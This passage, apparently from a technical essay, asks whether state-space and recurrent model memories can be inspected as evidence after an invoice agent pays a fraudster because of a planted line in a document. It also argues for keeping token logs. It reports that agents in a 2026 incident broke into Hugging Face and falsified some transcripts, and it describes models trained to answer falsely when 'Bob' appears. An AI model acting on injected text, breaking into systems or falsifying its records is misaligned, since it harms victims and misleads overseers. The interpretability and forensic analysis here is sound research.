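Most tools for examining language models come from research on transformers. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) argues that state-space models are harder to interpret because they pass information along implicitly in the hidden state and have no attention weights to visualise. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), it is still an open question whether a fixed-size state changes the concepts a model learns.

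Paulo and colleagues took three methods that work on transformers and tried them on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. The one that bears most directly on memory is steering. Researchers collect examples in which a model shows some behaviour $z$ and examples in which it does not, average the model's internal activations over each set, and subtract. Adding the difference back while the model runs pushes it towards the behaviour. The team computed the same difference for the recurrent state of each layer $\ell$:

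$$\Delta s_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

Adding this vector to the state changed the behaviour of both models. Steering the state and the ordinary activations together had a slightly larger effect than steering the activations alone, though less than the sum of the two separate effects. Steering the state is more convenient in one way, because ordinary steering adds the vector at every generated token. The team added a state vector for "use French" once, just before the answer, and a story about dogs came out in French.

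The other two methods read the residual stream, the vector for the current token as it passes from layer to layer. The tuned lens is a trained linear map that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. It worked on the recurrent models much as it does on transformers. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The researchers trained models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions without "Bob" to find the correct answer, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

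A logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on a transformer of similar size, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector for unusual activations scored 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on the transformer. Recurrent models therefore appear to be about as readable as transformers in the place where researchers usually look. Neither experiment read the recurrent state, so the experiments provide little evidence about the memory itself.

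Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, did read it. They built a lens that translates a recurrent state into words. For each layer they computed how a small change in the state $s_{\ell,t}$ would change the model's final activations $Z$, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ gives a vector that the model's own output layer can convert into a ranking of words. The top words are roughly the ones the state is pushing the model to say. The method uses only derivatives of the model and never trains on the concepts it is meant to find.

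The lens was tested on six kinds of question that have a known intermediate step, and scored on how high it ranked the concept for that step. On a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, reading the state beat applying the same method to the residual stream on all six. The state scored 0.795 against 0.460 on arithmetic with several operations, and 0.706 against 0.303 on correcting typing errors. On poetry, both scores were close to zero. Combining the two readings was better than either alone on five of the six, so the residual stream shows some things that the state does not.

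One prompt asks what lies north of the US state where the Space Needle stands. The text never names Seattle, but the lens ranked "Seattle" first in one layer's state from the end of the word "Needle" until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top hundred while the model processed "its northern border". This kind of reading would be useful to an investigator because it finds something the model inferred and still carries but never wrote down.

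A second prompt shows the risk of relying on the lens. The model had to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May and give the month's number. It answered correctly, yet "May" was never among the top hundred words that the lens read from the state. If an inspector used the lens to search the invoice agent's state for the fraudster's account and found nothing, she could not conclude that the account was absent.

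Wang and Reid also gave the models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five words in any layer. Towards the end of the list, the count averaged 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. They present these counts as what the lens can recover, which may be much less than the state contains. For Mamba-2, the count was only 3.1 when they read 23 layers instead of all 63 that the lens covers, which fits the argument that an inspector has to cover the whole state.

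Editing both the state and the residual stream along a word's direction could make Mamba-2 ready to output that word in 333 of 335 trials. When the task required a further step of reasoning from the word, such edits often made the model output the word itself instead of the answer that followed from it. An inspector who finds an account number in the state therefore doesn't know whether the agent would pay that account. The study included one hybrid model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5. The lens left out that model's KV cache, so Wang and Reid describe their combined reading of it as incomplete.

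A state's contents can also stay hidden until someone finds the right way to display them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes small Mamba models that learned to memorise pairs of keys and values. The numbers in their hidden states showed no clear pattern, but the stored pairs became visible once the researchers projected the states onto the vocabulary. The researchers knew which pairs the models were supposed to store, which an investigator of a real incident would not know.

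### Taking a state apart into its writes

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the updates that build up the state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called atoms, and reproduces any given activation by adding up a few of them. Atoms are usually vectors, but Young gave them the form of a Gated DeltaNet write, $u_i w_i^\top$, so an atom can take the place of a write.

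Young trained the dictionary on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model. To test it, he replaced one head's write with an atom that was active at that token, let the model continue, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. The atom changed these probabilities less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In the ninth layer, the median shift was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 after deletion, and 2.02 with a random atom. In the first layer, it was 2.07 with the atom and 2.82 after deletion, so even with the atom the model's predictions were not close to the originals.

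Because the update rule is simple, one can also estimate what a small write will do later. If someone adds $\varepsilon\, u_i w_i^\top$ to the state at token $t_0$, the score of a given word at token $t$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon \left(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s\right) (w_i \cdot q_t)\,(u_i \cdot e)$$

where the $\alpha_s$ are the decay gates, $q_t$ is the query that reads the state, and $e$ is the word's vector in the output layer. The effect shrinks with every decay step, and it is large only if the query matches the atom's key and the atom's value points towards the word. For eight atoms that Young examined, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects. In a broader test with 2,000 single edits it predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

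A formula like this would help show what influenced an output, since it connects one write to one later word. So far it holds for one small model. When Young repeated the substitution test on Qwen3.5-4B, the atoms beat deletion at 48% of positions, which is no better than chance, and the formula also failed. The 4B model's dictionary had reproduced its states more accurately than the 0.8B model's dictionary had, so a dictionary can describe a state's contents well without dividing it into the pieces that the model uses. On a small Mamba-2 model, the atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of positions, but the formula did not carry over. Two dictionaries trained from different random starting points also shared fewer than 1% of their atoms, so an inspector could not reuse the labels from one for the other.

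### Readable for a limited number of steps

Even with perfect tools, some information can be read from a state only for a while. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) examines how long certain recurrent models can keep track of something that changes with each input. In these models, which include Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the update is linear in the old state, apart from an added term.

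Three cups that someone keeps swapping around have six possible arrangements. Suppose a model represents each arrangement $g$ by a vector $c_g$. Swapping the same two cups twice changes nothing, so the combined update for those two swaps, $F(h) = Ah + b$, should return every $c_g$ to itself. Subtracting this condition for two arrangements gives

$$A\,(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

The matrix $A$ must leave the differences between arrangements exactly as they are. If the state has drifted by a small error $\delta$ from one arrangement's vector towards another's, the update therefore preserves the error too:

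$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta$$

Errors accumulate in an exact linear tracker because it cannot pull a slightly wrong state back to the nearest correct vector, as a model with a nonlinear update can.

To measure the consequences, Chung and colleagues divided the average spread of the states for one arrangement by the smallest distance between the centres of two arrangements. An inspector can reliably tell the arrangements apart while this ratio stays below one half. The researchers trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. On the six-arrangement task, two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention kept at least 90% accuracy for 200 steps, while one-layer versions did not learn the task. Simple nonlinear networks maintained that accuracy for all 1,000 steps. Among the linear-update models that learned the task, the step at which the ratio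 passed one half predicted how long the model stayed accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

The models usually failed somewhat later, when the ratio was close to one. Since the researchers measured the spread through the model's own output layer, a state that has become unreadable is also of little use to the model. If errors have carried a state all the way to a neighbouring arrangement, an inspector will read off the wrong arrangement with no sign of trouble, and she can discover the mistake only by comparing it with a record of the swaps. The experiments cover only small puzzles of this kind, and Chung and colleagues suggest that a hybrid's attention or nonlinear layers might supply the correction that the linear updates lack.

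## The case that the record belongs in a log outside the model

The investigator in the invoice case had a 434 MB state and none of the documents the agent had read. Everything the agent processed that day, including those documents, would have fit in a file of less than one megabyte. If the company had kept that file, she could have read the forged invoice. On this view, a model's memory is a poor place to keep evidence whatever the architecture, and the company's real mistake was throwing away the text.

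### Everything in the memory comes from the tokens

Write $\theta$ for the trained weights and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens so far. The KV cache $C_t$ of a transformer and the state $s_t$ of a recurrent model are then

$$C_t = G_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad s_t = F_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A transformer's cache and a recurrent state are different functions of the same input. Anyone with the weights and the token log can compute either one, so neither can contain anything about the input that is missing from the log. Two different histories that end in the same recurrent state still have different logs. A company that keeps the log therefore keeps the input record whichever model it runs. If it deletes the log, it loses the record even with a transformer, as soon as the server clears the cache.

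For this to work, the log has to contain every token in order, including those users never see. It has to include the model's output because the software usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, so a second run could pick different ones. If the model reads images, the log also has to include the image files.

The argument also assumes that the memory starts empty and that everything enters it as tokens. Both assumptions hold for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 in ordinary use, but they fail when one agent receives part of another's KV cache, or when an operator carries fast weights from one conversation to the next. In the second case the state depends on every earlier conversation, so the log has to go back to the first of them. If the operator deletes conversations after a month, no one can trace those weights back to all the text that shaped them.

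### What a log costs

A token identifier is a number that gives a token's place in the vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so each identifier needs 18 bits and fits in four bytes.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful comparison because it is a pure transformer with a published configuration. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. With one key and one value per head and two bytes per number, the cache takes

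$$80 \times 2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

This is 81,920 times the size of the identifier. Storing the cache at one byte per number would halve the ratio to 40,960. The table compares the log with the memories of the models discussed earlier.

| Record after 100,000 tokens | Size | Multiple of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Token log | 0.4 MB | 1 |
| Kimi K3, recurrent state | 434 MB | about 1,100 |
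| Kimi K3, KV cache | 2.7 GB | about 6,800 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), KV cache | 3.1 GB | about 7,700 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, KV cache | 32.8 GB | about 82,000 |

Kimi K3's recurrent state is small compared with a KV cache but larger than a log of the text. The log, which keeps the complete text in order, would take less space than the lossy recurrent state until the model had processed about 109 million tokens, roughly a hundred times the longest context.

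An agent that processes 200,000 tokens on each of 250 working days produces about 200 MB of log a year, so storage is a poor reason to delete it. Confidentiality is a better reason, because a log of supplier documents contains bank details and contract terms that anyone who obtains the file can read. AI companies' terms for storing customer data reflect this concern.

### How long services keep caches and transcripts

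OpenAI reuses the KV cache when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. According to its documentation, this prompt cache holds the keys and values, "not the tokens themselves". For GPT-5.6 and later models, an entry lasts at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the customer pays more. Older models that offer a choice of settings keep entries by default for around 30 minutes and at most 24 hours. For customers whose contracts rule out storage of their data, entries on those models typically expire by default after five to ten idle minutes. OpenAI's rules on customer data limit storage of these keys and values on its machines to 24 hours.

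Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps entries for less time. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, they last five minutes by default or an hour at extra cost, and each use restarts that period. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, removes ordinary entries within an hour of their last use.

Transcripts usually last much longer. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Some of its services store whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep the content of API conversations by default, but its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard period of up to 30 days. Both give a limit of two years for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag. Anthropic keeps transcripts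 of local coding sessions for six years by default for organisations that use its Compliance API, a service for supervising employees' use of Claude.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, even for customers whose contracts had ruled out any storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The company keeps prompts and outputs for this purpose, but does not extend the life of the caches.

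Other customers can still sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering a request. Anthropic holds cache entries in memory until they expire even for these customers, and treats this as compatible with the contract. The cache may therefore be the only trace on the provider's side for minutes or hours, and what someone could learn from it depends on how readable it is.

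A customer with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own log. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the type of suspected risk but not the text. If they raise an alarm, the customer has to investigate it with its own records.

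Those records may be incomplete even if the customer saves every request and reply. OpenAI starts each prompt with instructions that customers don't see, and providers may withhold a model's raw reasoning. In the invoice case, the company's log would contain the forged document but perhaps not the reasoning that led to the payment. Only the provider has the full token sequence, and it may delete that within a month. The supplier whose money went to the fraudster might not complain until its invoice was overdue. By then the cache would have been gone for weeks, and the provider's transcript might be gone too.

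Users can also remove evidence by deleting chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when someone deletes a chat in the consumer version of Claude, the company deletes it from its storage systems within 30 days.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the product after its sale, and supervise its operation. Many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing are classed as high-risk.

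Article 12 specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves open which events are relevant. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each model run, which helps to identify the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. A provider could arguably comply with much less than a complete token log.

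According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular can shorten this period. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an industrial company's draft compliance guide, lists the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6) for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

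None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the company in the example could delete its logs without breaching these articles.

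A voluntary standard goes further on what the log should contain. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents in a companion report. Their auditability principle is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. They ask developers to log inputs, the tools an agent uses and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. They also ask deployers to protect the logs against tampering, and operators of multi-agent systems to keep the logs consistent across agents.

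The Act's articles and the auditability principle call for records of events, not for storage of a KV cache, a recurrent state or any other internal values. Bengio and colleagues also want the reasoning traces to include how retrieved information influenced decisions, which comes close to asking why the agent acted. But a log can record that influence only as far as the model states it, and a document can influence a model that never mentions it.

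Investigations already depend on such logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. A token log can accurately record what a model read and wrote but still be wrong about what happened, if the model can make one command look like another. The company using the invoice agent would therefore want the bank's record of the payment as well as its own log.

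### What a log leaves open

With a complete log, the investigator can establish what went into the model. She can find the planted line at token 40,000 and the payment at token 45,000. She still has to work out what information the model could use when it paid, and whether the planted line caused the payment.

For a pure transformer, the log is nearly enough to establish what the model could draw on. Every token in the context had an entry in the KV cache, so an auditor only needs to know which tokens were in the context at a given moment. The log therefore has to record each time the software shortened the context. For example, Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool results from the context while an agent is running, but a plain transcript would still show them.

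For a recurrent model, the same log shows only that the model read the planted line. About 5,000 more tokens then changed the model's state before the payment, and their effect depended on gates that the log does not contain. Logging makes the architecture irrelevant to establishing what the model read, but not to establishing what it still remembered.

The log is no better at showing causes in either architecture, because several hundred other documents came before the payment along with the planted line.

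People who favour logs can reply that the investigator does not have to stop at reading. With the weights and the log, she can run the model again over the first 45,000 tokens and recover the cache or the state as it was at the payment, which the file from the end of the day could not give her. How closely a rerun matches the original depends on the software and hardware. She can also test the cause directly, by estimating how much the planted line raised the probability of the payment:

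$$\Delta = P(\text{payment} \mid \text{log}) - P(\text{payment} \mid \text{log without the planted line})$$

To estimate the second probability, she has to delete the line and have the agent regenerate everything after it. If she kept the agent's original notes from after token 40,000, they might repeat the fraudster's account number and lead to the payment even without the line. She also has to supply the tools' replies, and run the agent many times both with and without the line because its output varies between runs.

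These experiments are cheap. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Opus 5.5 at four dollars per million input tokens, so reading 45,000 tokens costs 18 cents. Both versions share the first 40,000 tokens, and reading those from the prompt cache costs less than a cent per run. The agent's output and any further requests cost extra, but a few hundred runs would still cost little compared with a stolen payment.

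The test needs only the model's outputs, so it works even if no one can read the model's memory. A customer can run it through an API as long as the provider still offers the same model with the same hidden instructions.

Reading the recovered memory is harder. A recurrent state from token 45,000 is another 434 MB file, and the lens that missed "May" in Wang and Reid's experiment could also miss an account number. But the investigator can now run the model from that state, ask it about the delivery terms, and compare its answer with the text in the log. If the model repeats the planted line word for word, and the line doesn't appear again after token 40,000, the state must still have held it when the agent paid. If the model cannot repeat the line, it may be gone, or it may survive in a form that influences payments but that the model can't quote.

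## How much of the input a fixed-size state retains

When the investigator restores the agent's state and asks the model to quote the delivery terms, she tests what the model can retrieve, which may be less than the state contains. She could also train a separate network, a decoder, to turn the state into text. The decoder might recover details that the model cannot quote, but it might also miss some that the model can.

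The information in a fixed-size state can differ from what the model can retrieve from it and from what an outside reader can recover. Apart from lucky guesses, neither the model nor the reader can get out more than the state contains. But the model may retrieve information that the reader can't recover, and vice versa. Most experiments measure only retrieval or only recovery.

### How many tokens a state could hold

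The size of the state sets an upper limit on its contents. Configuration files on Hugging Face for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters list 64 layers, 5,120 channels per layer and 16 state values per channel, which makes

$$64 \times 5120 \times 16 = 5{,}242{,}880 \text{ numbers}$$

At 16 bits per number, the state takes up 84 million bits. The vocabulary has about 50,280 tokens, so each token carries at most $\log_2 50280 \approx 15.6$ bits, and the state has room for about 5.4 million tokens. This excludes the convolution buffers, which would add a quarter to the memory.

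In Mamba-2, each head has a state matrix, whose dimensions *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calls the head dimension and the state size. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) lists the configurations of two large Mamba-2 models, a 56-layer model from NVIDIA and a 64-layer model from Mistral. Both have 128 heads per layer, each with a 64 by 128 state matrix. The table shows the same calculation for these two models, for Kimi K3's recurrent layers, and for a small Gated DeltaNet model used in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026).

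| Model | Numbers in the state | Bits per token, at most | Tokens the state could hold at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 5.2 million | 15.6 | 5.4 million |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340 million parameters | 6.3 million | 15.0 | 6.7 million |
| NVIDIA's Mamba-2, 8 billion parameters | 58.7 million | 18.0 | 52 million |
| Mistral's Codestral Mamba, 7.3 billion parameters | 67.1 million | 15.0 | 72 million |
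| Kimi K3, recurrent layers | 108.5 million | 17.3 | 100 million |

K3's servers store each number in 32 bits, which doubles its figure, so the counting proof starts to apply at 200 million tokens. The 47 million numbers in Qwen3.5's recurrent state, at 16 bits each, would have room for 38 million tokens even if the model's vocabulary had a million entries.

The table's figures are conservative for ordinary prose, because predictable tokens need fewer bits. The small Gated DeltaNet model has a perplexity of 27.3 on Wikipedia text, so it needs an average of $\log_2 27.3 \approx 4.8$ bits to identify the next token. A state that stored text at that rate could hold about three times as much prose as the table shows.

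Like K3, the other models stay far below their limit in normal use, so any loss before they reach it must come from the update rule or limited precision.

The delta rule uses the space inefficiently, because each key-value pair takes up 4,096 bits of the matrix while a token needs 15. A head with keys of length 256 can return exact values for at most 256 linearly independent keys, and the Gated DeltaNet model has 96 heads. If each pair stored one token, the memory would be full after 24,576 tokens, or 0.4% of the table's figure. A trained layer could pack several tokens into one value, but the rule doesn't require it to.

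Limited precision removes more of the input. Suppose one component of a Mamba state loses 10% of its value at each token, and new writes roughly replace the loss. After 73 tokens, what remains of an old write is less than 1/2,048 of the component's value. A standard 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant bits, so the remainder is smaller than the rounding error. For a trace to last 100,000 tokens, the component could lose at most about 0.008% per token. A model can learn to keep some components that steady, but later writes to them blend with what is already there.

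### How much a state has to hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out how large a state must be for copying. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$ and then has to write it out again. Its answer depends only on the state at the end of the string, so each state can produce only one answer. A model with $|S|$ possible states can therefore copy at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ strings, and its chance of failure is

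$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

If a state is ten bits too small for a random string, the model copies the string correctly with probability at most 1 in 1,024. The copying bound therefore implies that a model fails on almost every random string that is even slightly too long for its state. This is stronger than the counting proof, which showed only that some histories must share a state once there are more histories than states.

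Lookup has a similar memory requirement. Suppose a model reads a phone book with $n$ names and must then be able to give anyone's number. Two books that differ in even one number require different answers to at least one question, so they need different states. With $m$ possible numbers per name, the state needs at least $n \log_2 m$ bits. For 70 names with ten-digit numbers, this is about 2,300 bits, a tiny fraction of the 84 million bits in the Mamba model's state.

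Copying and lookup are extreme demands because the model must reproduce the exact text. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, asked how much memory a model needs just to predict well. They studied hidden Markov sources, which produce symbols according to a randomly changing condition that the observer never sees directly. In their main example, an alarm sounds at 90% of time steps in one condition and 10% in the other, and the condition switches with probability 0.2 at each step.

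Everything useful about past alarms fits into one number, the probability that the source is now in the noisy condition. A finite memory has to round this number after every step. The rounding errors do not pile up, because each update also pulls two different estimates closer together. If rounding adds an error of at most $\eta$ and the update shrinks the old error by a factor $\kappa$, then an estimate that starts out exact satisfies

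$$e_{t+1} \le \kappa\, e_t + \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_t \le \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}$$

For the alarm, Feng and Meng's formula gives $\kappa = 0.6$, so the error never exceeds 2.5 times the error of a single rounding. Memory on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits is therefore enough to answer any question about the future, however distant, within a relative error of about $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their construction uses 29 states, which fit in five bits.

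Generating the future takes more memory than answering questions about it. With $K$ states, a model can use at most $K$ different next-token distributions, so at nearly every step it generates from one that is slightly wrong. These errors add up, so keeping the total within $\varepsilon$ over $T$ tokens requires a finer estimate at each step, which can take on the order of $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits. For the alarm source, the construction uses nine bits to generate 100 symbols and 12 bits to generate 10,000. The true requirement is somewhere between these figures and the proven minimums of three and four bits, respectively.

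The dependence on $T$ disappears if the model may keep private randomness, because it can then draw a condition from its estimate once and simulate the source from there. This takes 31 states for the alarm. The dependence also disappears if the error allowance applies to each token separately, as it does when developers compare models by perplexity.

A model can therefore predict very well and keep almost no record of its input. After a million time steps, an investigator could read from the five-bit state roughly how likely the noisy condition is, but not when the alarm sounded. The extra memory for generation would not help her, because it holds a more precise version of the same estimate.

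Other tasks do require a state to retain past inputs. Feng and Meng also consider a running count of the ones among the last 512 bits of a stream. The count fits in ten bits, but an exact counter needs 512 bits of memory because each update has to subtract the bit that leaves the window. If a typical error of 2.5 is acceptable, 47 bits are enough.

Language is much richer than an alarm, and a contract may be quoted word for word fifty pages later, so a good language model has reason to keep some exact text. Feng and Meng prove the matching upper and lower bounds for generation only for sources with two hidden conditions. But their lower bound on the total error applies to any source, such as a large model continuing a prompt, and covers everything that persists between tokens, including a hybrid's KV cache. The memory this bound requires in practice depends on how varied the large model's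 next-token distributions are, which they leave as an empirical question.

### What the models can retrieve

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) reports that its model solved synthetic copying tasks, even on inputs of more than a million tokens. This is evidence that a fixed-size state can retain information for a very long time, but not that it can retain a large amount.

Jelassi and colleagues separated these two abilities with two lookup tasks. In both, the model read a string of random tokens and a short key taken from that string, and had to produce the tokens that followed the key. When the key came after the string, the model had to keep the whole string because any part of it could be the key. Recurrent models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer ones. When the key came first, the model could ignore everything that did not match it, and the recurrent models handled longer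 strings perfectly.

The investigator always asks her questions after the agent has read the document. If the invoice agent was told to watch for new bank details, its state probably kept the fraudster's account number better than the rest of the delivery terms. A recurrent model is weakest when she asks about a clause that the agent had no reason to look for as it read.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested models pretrained on ordinary text, comparing Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the passage out a third time without a mistake. Even the smallest transformer did far better than the largest Mamba. When the words were in random order, the largest Mamba failed on every 300-token passage. Such a passage carries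 at most 4,700 bits, about 0.006% of what the state could hold.

The phone-book test gave a similar result. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer found the right number more often than the largest Mamba, although storing the numbers from 70 entries takes only 2,300 bits. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that attention makes copying easier to learn. They tested first-generation Mamba models, and newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet have better update rules.

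*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* reports newer measurements for a Gated DeltaNet model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The test puts one fact in a long stretch of filler text, with a question about it at the end. The model retrieved the fact every time at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, 83% of the time at 8,000, and 14% of the time at 32,000. The longest input takes up about 0.5% of the nominal capacity in the table. Part of the decline may come from the short training sequences, since the longest input is 16 times their length.

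The paper's remedy, called HOLA, gives each recurrent layer a small exact cache of 64 key-value pairs. The layer chooses them by how strongly each token changed the state matrix. In the notation used here, the size of that change is

$$m_t = \beta_t\, \lVert v_t - \alpha_t M_{t-1} k_t \rVert$$

The part between the bars is the difference that the delta rule writes, so a large $m_t$ means the matrix predicted the value badly and the layer wrote a large correction. Each layer keeps the 64 pairs with the highest scores so far, however old they are. The table compares this rule with a cache that keeps the most recent 64 pairs.

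| | Gated DeltaNet | With a cache of recent pairs | With HOLA's cache | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted fact, 8,000 tokens | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0 |
| One planted fact, 32,000 tokens | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0 |
| FDA (extracting details from documents) | 11.7 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 46.1 |
| SWDE (another extraction test) | 29.0 | 29.9 | 35.9 | 25.9 |

The transformer's scores of zero come from a position-encoding method that fails beyond the training length, so they are not evidence of what a KV cache retains. At 32,000 tokens, HOLA's cache closes about half the gap between the plain recurrent model and perfect recall. On FDA, it closes about a quarter of the gap between the plain recurrent model and the transformer. The gains are smaller and less consistent with several planted facts. Each main result comes from a single training run.

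The extra cache took up about 30 MB at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and it gives an investigator some entries that belong to known tokens. With 24 layers of 64 pairs each, at most 1,536 different tokens have such an entry, which is under 5% of a 32,000-token input. An account number might well be among them, because it is hard to predict. But whoever planted the line could push its entries out by following it with a lot of surprising text.

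He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, proposed a similar cache earlier, in which a small trained network decides which entries to drop. They call forgetting "inevitable" for recurrent models with limited memory and no direct access to past tokens. That is certainly true for inputs longer than the limits in the first table. Today's models also forget parts of shorter inputs, but better training or a better update rule could change that.

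### What a decoder can rebuild

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) froze a trained Mamba model, let it read a passage, and copied its final state, including the convolution buffers, into a second Mamba model, the decoder. They then trained the decoder to reproduce the passage. They tested models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on passages of 4 to 256 tokens, training a separate decoder for each length.

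The score measures how much the rebuilt text overlapped with the original, with 100 a perfect match. The smallest model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. A 256-token passage carries at most 4,000 bits, and this model's state holds 9.4 million bits. Larger models generally scored higher, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion-parameter model at two of the lengths.

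The loss was uneven. The table gives the smallest model's scores at 256 tokens for different kinds of text.

| Text of 256 tokens | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

On news articles, Hossain and colleagues also measured the omission rate, the share of a token's occurrences in the original that are missing from the rebuilt text. Numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Among names, organisation names had the highest rate, at 35.8% and 12.3%. The wrong numbers were typically two or three characters long and differed from the original in two of those characters.

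Rarity in the training data may explain part of this. In a sample of the data, each distinct numeric token appeared 14 times on average, while words such as "the" and "a" appeared about 16,000 times each. Passages that were harder for the model to predict also lost more tokens. The effect of position is less clear, because Hossain and colleagues write that the models omitted early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but a caption in the same paper describes the opposite.

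As with Wang and Reid's lens, a failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is gone. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their method would not have reproduced earlier findings on sequence length if decoder errors were a serious problem. The objection applies most strongly to their random-number result, because they trained the decoders on ordinary text and used random numbers only for testing.

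A successful reconstruction can also mislead, because the decoder is itself a language model and can fill a gap with a likely word that the state never held. A rebuilt account number is better evidence of what the state held than a rebuilt "please find attached", if the investigator can check the number.

The details she most needs from the invoice agent's state are account numbers, amounts and company names, which these decoders lost most often. An eight-digit account number might take four tokens. If the decoder lost each token independently at the largest model's rate of 22.7%, it would rebuild the whole number about 36% of the time, even after a passage of only 256 tokens. When it fails, it tends to write a different number. Without the log, she could accuse the owner of an account that had nothing to do with the fraud.

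Because of the gap between dialects, a company that relied on reconstructed states to settle complaints would have less accurate records for customers who write in African American Vernacular English.

The study covers only one family of models, with states far smaller than Kimi K3's, and passages of at most 256 tokens, so its percentages can't be extended to an agent that has read 45,000 tokens. It does show that a state can lose exact details, or at least store them in a form that a decoder trained to find them can't recover, long before the state reaches its capacity.

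### What training rewards

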